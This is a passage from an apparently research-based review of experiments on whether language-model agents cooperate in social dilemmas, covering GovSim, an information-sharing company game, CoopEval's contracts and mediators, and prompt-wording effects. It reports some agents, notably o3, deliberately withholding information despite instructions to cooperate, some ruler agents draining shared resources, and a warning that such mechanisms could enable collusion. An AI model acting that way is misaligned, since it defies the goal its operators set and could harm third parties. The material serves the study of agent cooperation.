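GPT-4o's catches suggest that the stated limit mattered. Its agents had been fishing too little, and with the sentence their catch rose from 71 to 117 tons each over the year. A plain appeal to restraint is unlikely to have made them catch more, but learning the safe limit could have. In the reproduction, every GPT-4o-mini agent caught exactly 120 tons, the total from taking the stated limit each month.

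An experimenter could separate the number from the principle with four prompts:

| | No number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No principle | The ordinary prompt | "The safe catch this month is 10 tons each." |
| Principle | "What would happen if everyone caught as much as you plan to?" | The original sentence |

If the number is what makes agents cooperate more, both prompts on the right should help and the question on the left should not. If the principle is the cause, the question should help by itself, at least in models that can work out the answer. Llama-3-70B would suit this test well because it could already find the safe limit in the fishery. A fifth prompt could state a false limit of 20 tons. Agents that thought through what would happen if everyone took 20 should reject it, while agents that copied the number would empty the lake.

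Silverio et al. tested this with small open models. The original sentence did improve sustainability, but the gain came mainly from the numerical instruction and not from universalization itself. They also tried other kinds of social reasoning, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

This result weakens the moral interpretation but fits the view that models lack foresight. A selfish agent that learned the safe limit could cheat by taking slightly more. GPT-4o-mini's agents did not do this. They may have been willing to cooperate and needed only to know the right amount. Or they may have repeated the one relevant number they were given, which would make the effect another case of behaviour following the prompt. The prompt with the false limit would help decide between these explanations.

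An alternative to supplying a number is to have agents explicitly consider future consequences. Borah cites work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in which agents that did this sustained shared resources better than short-sighted agents.

### When helping costs nothing

In GovSim, an agent that overfishes may be greedy, distrustful or bad at planning. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a task in which an agent gains nothing by refusing to help, so the task is not a social dilemma. This makes it the most direct test so far of whether models that fail to cooperate are unable or unwilling to do so.

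Ten copies of a model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with different ones. Every agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, any number of times. Each submitted task earns the agent $10,000. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt instructs all agents to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

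An agent's best policy is to request everything it needs, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that follows this policy finishes about 204 tasks. To find out why the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies. With automatic requests, a program requests every missing piece and the agents decide whether to send it, so a low score should indicate unwillingness. With automatic replies, the agents receive everything they ask for, so a low score should indicate incompetence.

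They also tried three remedies. One was a protocol that spelled out the best policy in three steps, and another was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent. The third, limited visibility, hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the notes that each agent had written to itself, in case comparisons with others were making the agents competitive. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's result, averaged over five runs:

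| | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | With protocol | With bonus | With limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
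| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Yadav and colleagues classify o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as limited by cooperation. These models completed over 90% of the possible tasks when replies were automatic, but less than 20% when they had to send replies themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model limited by competence, since it answered requests well but asked for too little. GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both cooperation and competence. Newer models have since replaced all of these 2025 models, but the results show that poor performance in the same game can have opposite causes.

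If the classification is right, the bonus should help unwilling models most and the protocol should help less competent ones. This holds for o3, which completed 191% more tasks with the bonus and 83% more with the protocol. GPT-5-mini is an exception, because it was classified as having a cooperation problem but improved more with the protocol (99%) than with the bonus (75%). For o3-mini, the bonus and the protocol had similar effects, 20% and 25%. The protocol raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's output by only 21%. The protocol also isn't purely a remedy for incompetence, because one of its three steps is to send what other agents request.

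Limited visibility more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output and raised o3-mini's by 29%, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparisons with others had made the smaller models defensive or competitive, while Claude Sonnet 4 had used the public information to coordinate. Because the agents also lost their own notes under limited visibility, the results can't show which change mattered.

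The test with automatic requests also measures more than willingness to help. Automating the requests should have made the game easier, yet o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 19%. Some of that loss came from agents failing to submit tasks they could already complete, rather than refusing to help. Among tasks for which an agent already held all four pieces, o3's agents submitted only 43% and o3-mini's 61%, whereas both submitted all of them when replies were automatic. The program sends requests to every holder of every missing piece in every round, and the number of messages may have distracted the agents from their own work.

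The best evidence that agents deliberately withheld information comes from the private notes they wrote before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. They appeared in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, so there is little reason to think that o3-mini withheld information on purpose.

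Even for o3, unwillingness and misjudgement are hard to separate. With the bonus, a selfish agent would have sent every piece that anyone requested. o3's agents answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, and the group still completed only half of the possible tasks. One agent called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could keep what it needed. The sender always keeps its copy, so o3's agents may have withheld information deliberately because they misunderstood what they would lose by sharing it.

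## The view that the rules of the game decide whether models cooperate

The fourth view is that capable models normally pursue the goal in their prompt and respond to what each action earns them, so designers who want cooperation should write rules that reward it instead of looking for a model with a good character. In the company game, for example, a bonus for each piece of information sent nearly tripled the output of o3's agents, though nobody had changed the agents' character.

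Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoopEval* that the rules of the game decide whether models cooperate. Kind personas and moral training can make models more cooperative, but only if every user and company chooses to apply them. Kind agents also earn fewer points than selfish ones in a one-shot dilemma, so competition tends to drive them out. A good rule should work even among agents that care only about their own points.

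### Defection without added rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The models played each other in every combination. One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma with these points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
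| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second was a three-player public-goods game. In the third, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes business from the other. Undercutting is profitable at every step, so rational sellers end up at 2, though both would earn more at 5.

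The prompts instructed each model to "maximize your total points", labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, and did not name the game. The labels therefore couldn't trigger cooperation in the way Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe. Gemini 3 Flash still recognized the game, calling it "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in one recorded answer.

With no added rules, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time in all four games. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, and in about a fifth of those in the public-goods game. This shows that the newer models could find the selfish action and follow an instruction to take it, but it is weak evidence about what they would do without that instruction.

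### How a rule can make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game.

The first was repetition with the same partner. The threat of permanent defection works here as it does with the standard points. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) points on average and defecting now earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating again earns at least as much when δ is at least one half.

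The experiment used a δ of 0.8, so cooperation would earn 10 points and defection 7. The models saw only the last three rounds, but even a three-round punishment is enough to deter defection, because the defector gains 1 point at once and then loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points.

In the reputation setup, players also played repeated rounds, but each player met a new partner every time and saw that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, players also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

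With mediation, a player can let a mediator choose for it, and everybody knows the mediator's plan. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

Contracts attach payments to actions. Suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player t points:

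| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| You defect | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 2 is more than 3 − t, and against a defector when t is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any payment t above 1, so cooperation is the dominant action and neither player has to trust the other. The prompt asked for whole numbers, so a payment of 2 would be enough.

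The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the repeated ones. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, for example if everyone refuses to sign, so the rules make cooperation reasonable but don't guarantee it.

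### What each mechanism achieved

The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero is what they would earn if everyone defected, and 100 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The figures for single games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
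| No added rule | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

This is the best evidence for the view that the rules determine whether models cooperate. The models, their goal and the action labels stayed the same, yet the average rose from 7% to 80% when players could sign contracts. Each combination of models had only three runs, but the averages are based on more than 50,000 decisions.

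The mechanisms also differed a lot in how well they worked. The theory doesn't predict this, because cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of them. Contracts may have done best because they leave players little to work out. Once the players have signed a good contract, cooperating is the better action. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

Contracts also need the most outside support, because somebody has to enforce the payments and the players need something to transfer to each other. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude in ways that harm everyone else.

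### When partners change

Cooperation fell sharply when the models met a new partner each round. They achieved 59% of the possible gain with a fixed partner, but only 32% when they saw the new partner's record and 23% when they saw a fuller record.

The models' responses to their partners' records help explain this. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, as one would expect. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so a player had little reason to build a good reputation.

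The fuller record should have helped, because it can show whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish somebody else. But it also made the prompt much longer, with lists of matches nested inside other lists. The models may have had trouble using the information, so the problem may have been partly how the prompt presented the rule.

Another result fits poorly with the claim that models respond to incentives. A good reputation is more valuable when another round is more likely. But when Tewolde and colleagues raised that probability from 0.7 to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, the gain under the simpler reputation rule fell from 54% to 32%. With a fixed partner, the gain hardly changed (86% and 84%), which is less surprising because 0.7 and 0.9 are both well above the threshold of one half.

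A better test would set the chance of another round below the threshold, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did in their tournaments. When that chance was one quarter, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating, as the view predicts, but GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating.

### Selection for payoff

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. All six models started with equal shares of a population. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it earned more than average and shrank if it earned less. The average gain rose from 59% to 99% under repetition, from 70% to 100% under mediation and from 80% to 100% under contracts. Without an added rule, it fell from 7% to 2%. The simulation doesn't work for reputation, where partners change every round.

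Under good rules, competition favours cooperative models, which is important support for the view. But the rise from 59% to 99% comes entirely from the changing mix of models, because no model learns during the simulation and the rules stay the same. A designer who writes good rules therefore still has to consider which models will take part. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning achieved 87% of the possible gain under mediation, while GPT-4o achieved only 24%.

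### Telling agents how similar they are

A rule can also change what players know about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), researchers told each model in the same prisoner's dilemma what percentage of its decision-making the other agent shared. The payoffs stay the same, and philosophers disagree about whether this information gives a player any reason to cooperate. According to causal decision theory, it doesn't in a one-shot game, because one player's choice can't affect the other's. Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence about what a similar player will choose. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so under this theory a player should cooperate whenever s is above one half.

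Under the same rule, six models switched from defection to cooperation as the stated similarity rose, but the other three did not. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

The researchers then changed the payoffs for five of the models. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at one half and made no real difference to the models' choices. Raising only the benefit from the other player's cooperation by 3 points lowers the threshold to one fifth, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B began to cooperate at much lower levels of similarity. These three models responded only to the change that moved the threshold, which is good evidence that they were weighing the payoffs.

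The results were less reassuring when the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the percentage, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Gemini barely changed, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Gemma, which had followed the payoffs closely under the original wording, now cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores even when the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

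Finally, the researchers calculated real scores from how often the models agreed on existing tests. When the scores came from a very hard exam, the models defected almost constantly and achieved only 2% of the possible gain, compared with 73% when the scores came from moral questions. A designer could therefore produce either outcome by choosing the test.

### Kings, elections and laws in GovSim

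Three projects from 2026 changed the institutions in games like GovSim.

Besides the king who may take everything that the others leave, Borah tested two other rulers. A boss also chooses last but has the same limit of $30 a round as everyone else. The second is a king who first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the survival rate over five runs for six of the eleven models:

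| | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The rules reduced survival without making greed profitable. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Suppose the king's three subjects take $15 each from a full pool of $120, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $20 and the pool refills, so the same choice over twelve rounds earns $240.

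Taking everything makes sense only in the last round. In the surviving runs that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o and o3 kings roughly followed this logic, taking little until the end and then a large share. Many of the other kings ruined the pool early. The new rule allowed them to do so, but a player who followed the incentives would not have.

#### Elected leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections. In most runs, eight agents harvest a shared stock for six rounds, and what they leave grows by a random factor between 1 and 3. Four of the agents are candidates, with personas ranging from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates publish their plans and the other four agents vote. Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived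 128.6% longer than groups without a leader.

The results for different kinds of leader suggest that the election itself was not the main cause. These are for GPT-4o with instructions to be honest:

| Leader | Runs that lasted all six rounds | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 rounds |
| Elected | 63% | 4.5 rounds |
| Fixed, prosocial | 90% | 5.8 rounds |
| Fixed, altruistic | 80% | 5.2 rounds |
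| Fixed, individualistic | 40% | 3.2 rounds |
| Fixed, competitive | 0% | 1.1 rounds |

A permanent leader with a prosocial persona did better than elected ones, and a permanent leader with a competitive persona did worse than no leader. The rule was the same in both cases, so the persona must have made the difference. Elections helped mainly by keeping competitive candidates out of office, since voters usually preferred prosocial or altruistic ones.

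The leaders also couldn't enforce their plans. Every agent still chose its own harvest, so a leader could influence the others only through what they read. Half the agents in the elected groups had special personas, and some of those agents harvested very little for themselves, which also weakens the comparison with leaderless groups.

#### Laws written by the agents

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes a version of GovSim in which the five agents can make binding rules. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round to avoid starving. They can propose laws as short computer programs that set catch limits, impose fines, move money or expel a member. Software tests each law, and a majority vote puts it into force.

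When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) without the power to make laws to 75.0% (30 of 40) with it. The runs were spread over eight models. The difference was significant before correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211). When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, the power to make laws saved only one group in 40.

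A treasury helped more. When the groups with the shrinking lake started with 100 units in reserve, 11 of 40 survived without starvation, and 10 of those kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, but the result supports the idea that a designer can achieve more by changing what is possible than by hoping agents will make sacrifices.

The agents' votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. A law that expelled a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would have to leave at once. It passed 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview showed nobody leaving. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the two laws take effect at different times. But adding one sentence to the ballot, without changing the law, could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5%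 to 91%.

### Rules also reach a model as text

Models in these experiments learn the rules mostly from their prompts, rather than by breaking them and being fined as a person might, so it is hard to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of its description. In the similarity study, the first prompt simply gave the percentage by which the model was similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean similar values or style, others correlated answers, and others answers drawn from the same distribution. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times until one reading predominated. That was sensible, but it means the results describe models that received a carefully edited explanation.

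The prompts in CoopEval were just as clear. They listed every payoff, gave the exact chance of another round and stated what the model should maximise. An agent that negotiates for a customer may have none of this information and have to guess what the other side wants, whether they will meet again and whether anyone will enforce a promise. Good behaviour under clear rules doesn't show what a model would do without them. The one-shot results are some cause for concern, because the newer models defected whenever the stated rules gave them no reason to cooperate.

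Clear rules don't always produce stable behaviour either. In a repeated game, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 75 percentage points when only the layout of its persona changed. In a public-goods game that let agents punish free-riders, o1-mini often contributed little. Tewolde and colleagues also used GPT-5.2, but with one standard prompt for each mechanism, so their averages don't show how much a different layout would change the results.

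An experimenter could test whether the rule or its presentation causes cooperation by presenting the contract that did best as a table, as a page of legal prose and as a message from the other player. If the models signed and cooperated equally often in all three formats, and stopped when the payment fell below 1 point, the rule itself would be the likely cause. Another version could leave out the payoffs and let the agents discover them over several rounds, which is closer to how people learn the rules of a market.

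## Does cooperation survive rewording that leaves the payoffs unchanged?

Rewording experiments change only the description of a game, whereas experiments on rules change the game itself. If behaviour depends on the rules, rewording should make no difference. If models fail because of poor foresight, rewording should matter only where it makes the consequences easier or harder to work out. If each model has its own way of playing, rewording may raise or lower cooperation rates, but the models should still rank in roughly the same order. If cooperation depends on the words in the prompt, small changes of wording should produce large reversals.

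Changing a game's labels or story affected cooperation in some tests but not in others. Three models no longer cooperated reliably when the actions were called Circle and Square instead of Cooperate and Defect. In GovSim, GPT-4-turbo sustained the shared resource when it was a lake but depleted it when it was a pasture. However, Llama-3.3-70B contributed just as much in a public-goods game when the game was described as a community project.

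### Three layouts of one persona

The 98% and 23% cooperation rates for GPT-5.2 come from an October 2026 study in which Ye and colleagues gave four models the same persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. Two copies of a model, both with the same layout, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each condition had 30 games. The figures below are changes in the cooperation rate compared with prose, in percentage points:

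| | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

Every change except GPT-5.2's 1.2-point change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop under the list runs from 62 to 88 points, so 30 games were enough to establish a large effect. The models named their action before giving a short reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice.

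The three texts are not quite equivalent. The prose persona tells the model to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". The list makes this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", and the extra emphasis might make a model more aggressive. The table helps check this because it repeats the list's four phrases word for word beside the headings Goal, Observation focus, Strategy and Style.

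GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of its decisions with the table and 23% with the list. Both versions contain the same phrases, so the gap must come from the layout or the headings. The heading "Style", for example, might make competitiveness sound like a manner rather than an aim. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell by 36 percentage points with both the list and the table, as one would expect if the phrases caused the drop. The experiment may therefore have measured a layout effect in GPT-5.2 and a wording effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

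The three versions are close enough to equivalent for this game, because a person would find the same goal and advice in each and would have no reason to cooperate almost always under one and rarely under another. But Ye and colleagues tried only one list, so the result doesn't show that lists in general discourage cooperation. Testing the same four phrases in an ordinary paragraph would show whether the bullet points matter.

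DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation changed much less under rewording than that of the other models. The rules view predicts this, but a model that cooperated regardless of the payoffs would be just as steady.

### How two copies can magnify a small difference

A prompt may change a model's own choices only a little, and the other player's reactions may do the rest. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs: tit-for-tat, one that chooses at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. For each program, they took the change in cooperation between two layouts and ignored its direction, so that opposite changes could not cancel out. If Δ₁ to Δ₄ are the changes against the programs and Δ is the change in self-play, their measure of amplification is

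A = |Δ| − (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|)/4.

For GPT-5.2's prose and list personas, the average change was 0.271 against the programs and 0.752 in self-play, which gives an A of 0.481. The table shows these sizes in percentage points:

| | Prose or list, against programs | Prose or list, self-play | Prose or table, against programs | Prose or table, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
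| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Self-play can magnify a difference in how often players defect unprovoked. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, but each also has a small chance of defecting unprovoked on any move. The probability that both cooperate for all ten rounds is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, if that chance is 2%, and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if it is 10%. The exponent is 20 because the two players make ten moves each.

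Over the whole game, the first pair would cooperate in about 84% of their decisions and the second in about 45%, a gap of 39 points. Against a program that always cooperates, the same players would cooperate 98% and 90% of the time, a gap of only 8 points.

An earlier paper on these experiments, from May 2026, allows a rough check. Ye and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 played against the program that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 more points per round with the table persona than with the prose one. Cooperating against this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so this is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in almost every round with the prose persona and defected in almost every round with the table. With the list, it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it cooperated in about 73% of rounds.

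With the list, GPT-5.2 defected on about 27% of its moves against an opponent that never provoked it. Two unforgiving players who defected unprovoked at that rate would cooperate in about 19% of their decisions, which is close to the two copies' rate of 23%.

The table persona doesn't fit this account. The model defected in every round against a friendly program, so it should have ruined cooperation with its own copy immediately, yet the copies cooperated 97% of the time. Most of them must have cooperated in the first round, when there was no history to react to, so something in the prompt must have changed the opening move, not the opponent's behaviour.

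The likely cause is how the prompts describe the opponent. A model facing a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed policy unknown to it, while a model in self-play is told that the other agent is another model with the same prompt framing. In the similarity experiments, this kind of information led several models to cooperate. The amplification measure therefore combines the effect of players reacting to each other with the effect of what they are told about their opponent. Giving both groups the same description of the opponent would separate the two effects.

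Feedback also requires players to respond to each other, and models differ in how strongly they do. In the prisoner's dilemma games of Han and colleagues, all five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. One of them, Qwen3, cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

### Moral language, risk and memory

Ye and colleagues also varied the prompt's description of the game while keeping the prose persona. The standard version names the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and offers the choices Cooperate and Defect. A moralised version omits the name and presents the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. A third version describes cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

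In a separate test, they presented the history of past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The figures below are changes in self-play, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

| | Moralised instead of standard | Risk instead of standard | Largest difference between memory layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3* | +4.7 | 6.2* |
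| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3* | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.2* | −6.7* | 1.0 |

For three of the models, these changes affected cooperation much less than the persona's layout did. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cooperation differed by 8.8 points between the moralised and risk texts, slightly more than its largest persona effect. The estimated effect of memory on Gemini's cooperation was 13.8 points, which is substantial but could be due to chance, so that result is inconclusive. The memory estimates for Claude and DeepSeek were small and also non-significant.

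Moral language had a small effect in three models, which is evidence against the simple view that wording controls cooperation. The moralised text practically states which option is wrong, yet it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by less than a point. This may be partly because Claude's cooperation had little room to rise. It had already cooperated in at least 78% of its decisions with the prose persona in the layout test.

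The risk text misdescribes the payoffs, so it isn't a fair rewording. Cooperating earns 0 or 3 points and defecting earns 1 or 5, so defecting has both the better worst case and the better best case. The text makes cooperation look more attractive than the payoffs warrant, yet only Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated significantly more, and DeepSeek-V3.2 cooperated less.

Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so its rate under the standard text was at most 80.7%. In the persona test, the same model with the same prose persona cooperated 98.2% of the time in a game that the prompt also called a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The standard text tells the model to maximise its total points, while the persona test's template asks for a "reasonable action". The experiment wasn't designed to test this difference in instructions, but it may explain the gap of at least 17.5 points, which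 is nearly as large as the effect of moral language.

### Business partners, friends and voters

Social framing changes who the players are or how they relate to each other. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, the broadest recent test, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for option A or option B. Anyone who votes for A survives, but those who vote for B survive only if at least half of all people vote for B.

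The first version of the prompt describes the payoffs for the individual voter. A voter who chooses A survives, and one who chooses B dies if less than 50% choose B. The second version describes the payoffs for the group. If more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each version 20 times, giving a single letter each time without seeing any other agent's answer.

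The models chose B in 4.3% of 1,640 answers to the first version and 68.8% of 1,640 answers to the second. Excluding answers that broke the format or avoided the choice, the shares were 4.5% and 76.5%. The Claude models and the three Mistral models never chose B under the first version. Under the second, the Claude models never chose A, and the Mistral models chose B 60 times out of 60.

This is strong evidence that wording affects how models vote, but it doesn't quite show that their cooperation is unstable, because the vote isn't a social dilemma. Everyone survives if everyone chooses A, so nobody needs to take a risk. Choosing B makes sense mainly for a voter who expects some others to choose it and wants to save them. Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but a model could choose A without being selfish.

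The second version also makes the safe option harder to find. It never states that people who choose A always survive, so the reader has to work this out from its two rules, and it mentions everyone surviving only in connection with B. Models that must answer with one letter cannot write out that reasoning. The foresight view could therefore explain part of the shift. If the sentence about A being safe were added to the second version and most models still chose B, misunderstanding would be a much less likely cause.

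DeepSeek's three models changed least, going from 15 to 21 votes for B out of 60. That difference could easily be due to chance, particularly since the 60 answers come from only three models at a very low temperature. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the steadiest model in the persona test. The agreement between the two results is suggestive, but the tasks have little in common and neither study can explain it.

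Wang and Zhang expected isolation to amplify framing effects, because agents that can't communicate have only the prompt to rely on. Their experiment can't test this because it had no comparison group of interacting agents. In the persona games, the difference between prose and list was larger for three of four models when two copies interacted.

#### An older experiment with business and friendship

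Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published an earlier test in 2024, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played four one-shot games under five cover stories, with 300 runs for each combination. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalyzed the results in *Same Game, Different Story*, which contains no new model runs. They read cooperation rates off the published charts, converted them to counts out of 300, and compared two of the stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends.

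In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates. In snowdrift, it is best only if the other player defects. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is best whatever the other does. Each cell gives the cooperation rate in the business story and then among friends:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8.7% → 32.3% | 0% → 98.7% | 3.3% → 91.3% |
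| Snowdrift | 13.0% → 34.0% | 0% → 99.0% | 14.0% → 93.0% |
| Stag hunt | 16.7% → 33.7% | 81.7% → 99.7% | 56.7% → 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19.0% → 43.3% | 100% → 100% | 86.0% → 100% |

The story changed both how often GPT-4 cooperated and how much the payoffs affected its choices. In the business story, it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in the prisoner's delight, as a player maximising its own points would. In the story about friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games.

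GPT-3.5's choices changed less between stories, but that isn't a sign of better judgement. In the business story, it cooperated only 19% of the time in a game where cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

Averaged over the three models and four games, the friendship story raised cooperation by 43.8 points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 30.7 points because they shrank every effect by 30% to test whether their conclusion would still hold. Their narrow confidence interval, from 29.7 to 31.6 points, covers only random variation in the reconstructed counts. It doesn't account for errors in reading the charts or indicate how other stories would affect cooperation.

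The two stories may also differ in relevant ways. The friends are aiming for a compromise, so a player can infer something about the other's intentions. In an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, people also cooperated at different rates depending on whether the same dilemma had a community-like or a market-like name.

In *GT-HarmBench*, adding explicit payoff numbers to a realistic scenario made models' choices more self-interested, and several models cooperated only when the prompt lacked such signs of a formal game. Adding the numbers doesn't strictly preserve the payoffs, because without them a model has to estimate how much each outcome is worth.

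### The language of the prompt

Translating a prompt should leave the game unchanged, but it can introduce mistakes. In the five-language study by Han and colleagues, the language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model. Differences between models and in how each model responded to language together accounted for most of the variation in cooperation across the study's combinations of model, language and payoff size.

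The Arabic and Chinese prompts wrongly told the models to maximise, so those two languages can't provide a clean test. Each model's sensitivity to payoff size also differed by a factor of about two between languages, with the largest swings in English for four of the five models. The wording of the template varied along with the language, so this comparison doesn't show that a culture associated with the language made the models cooperate.

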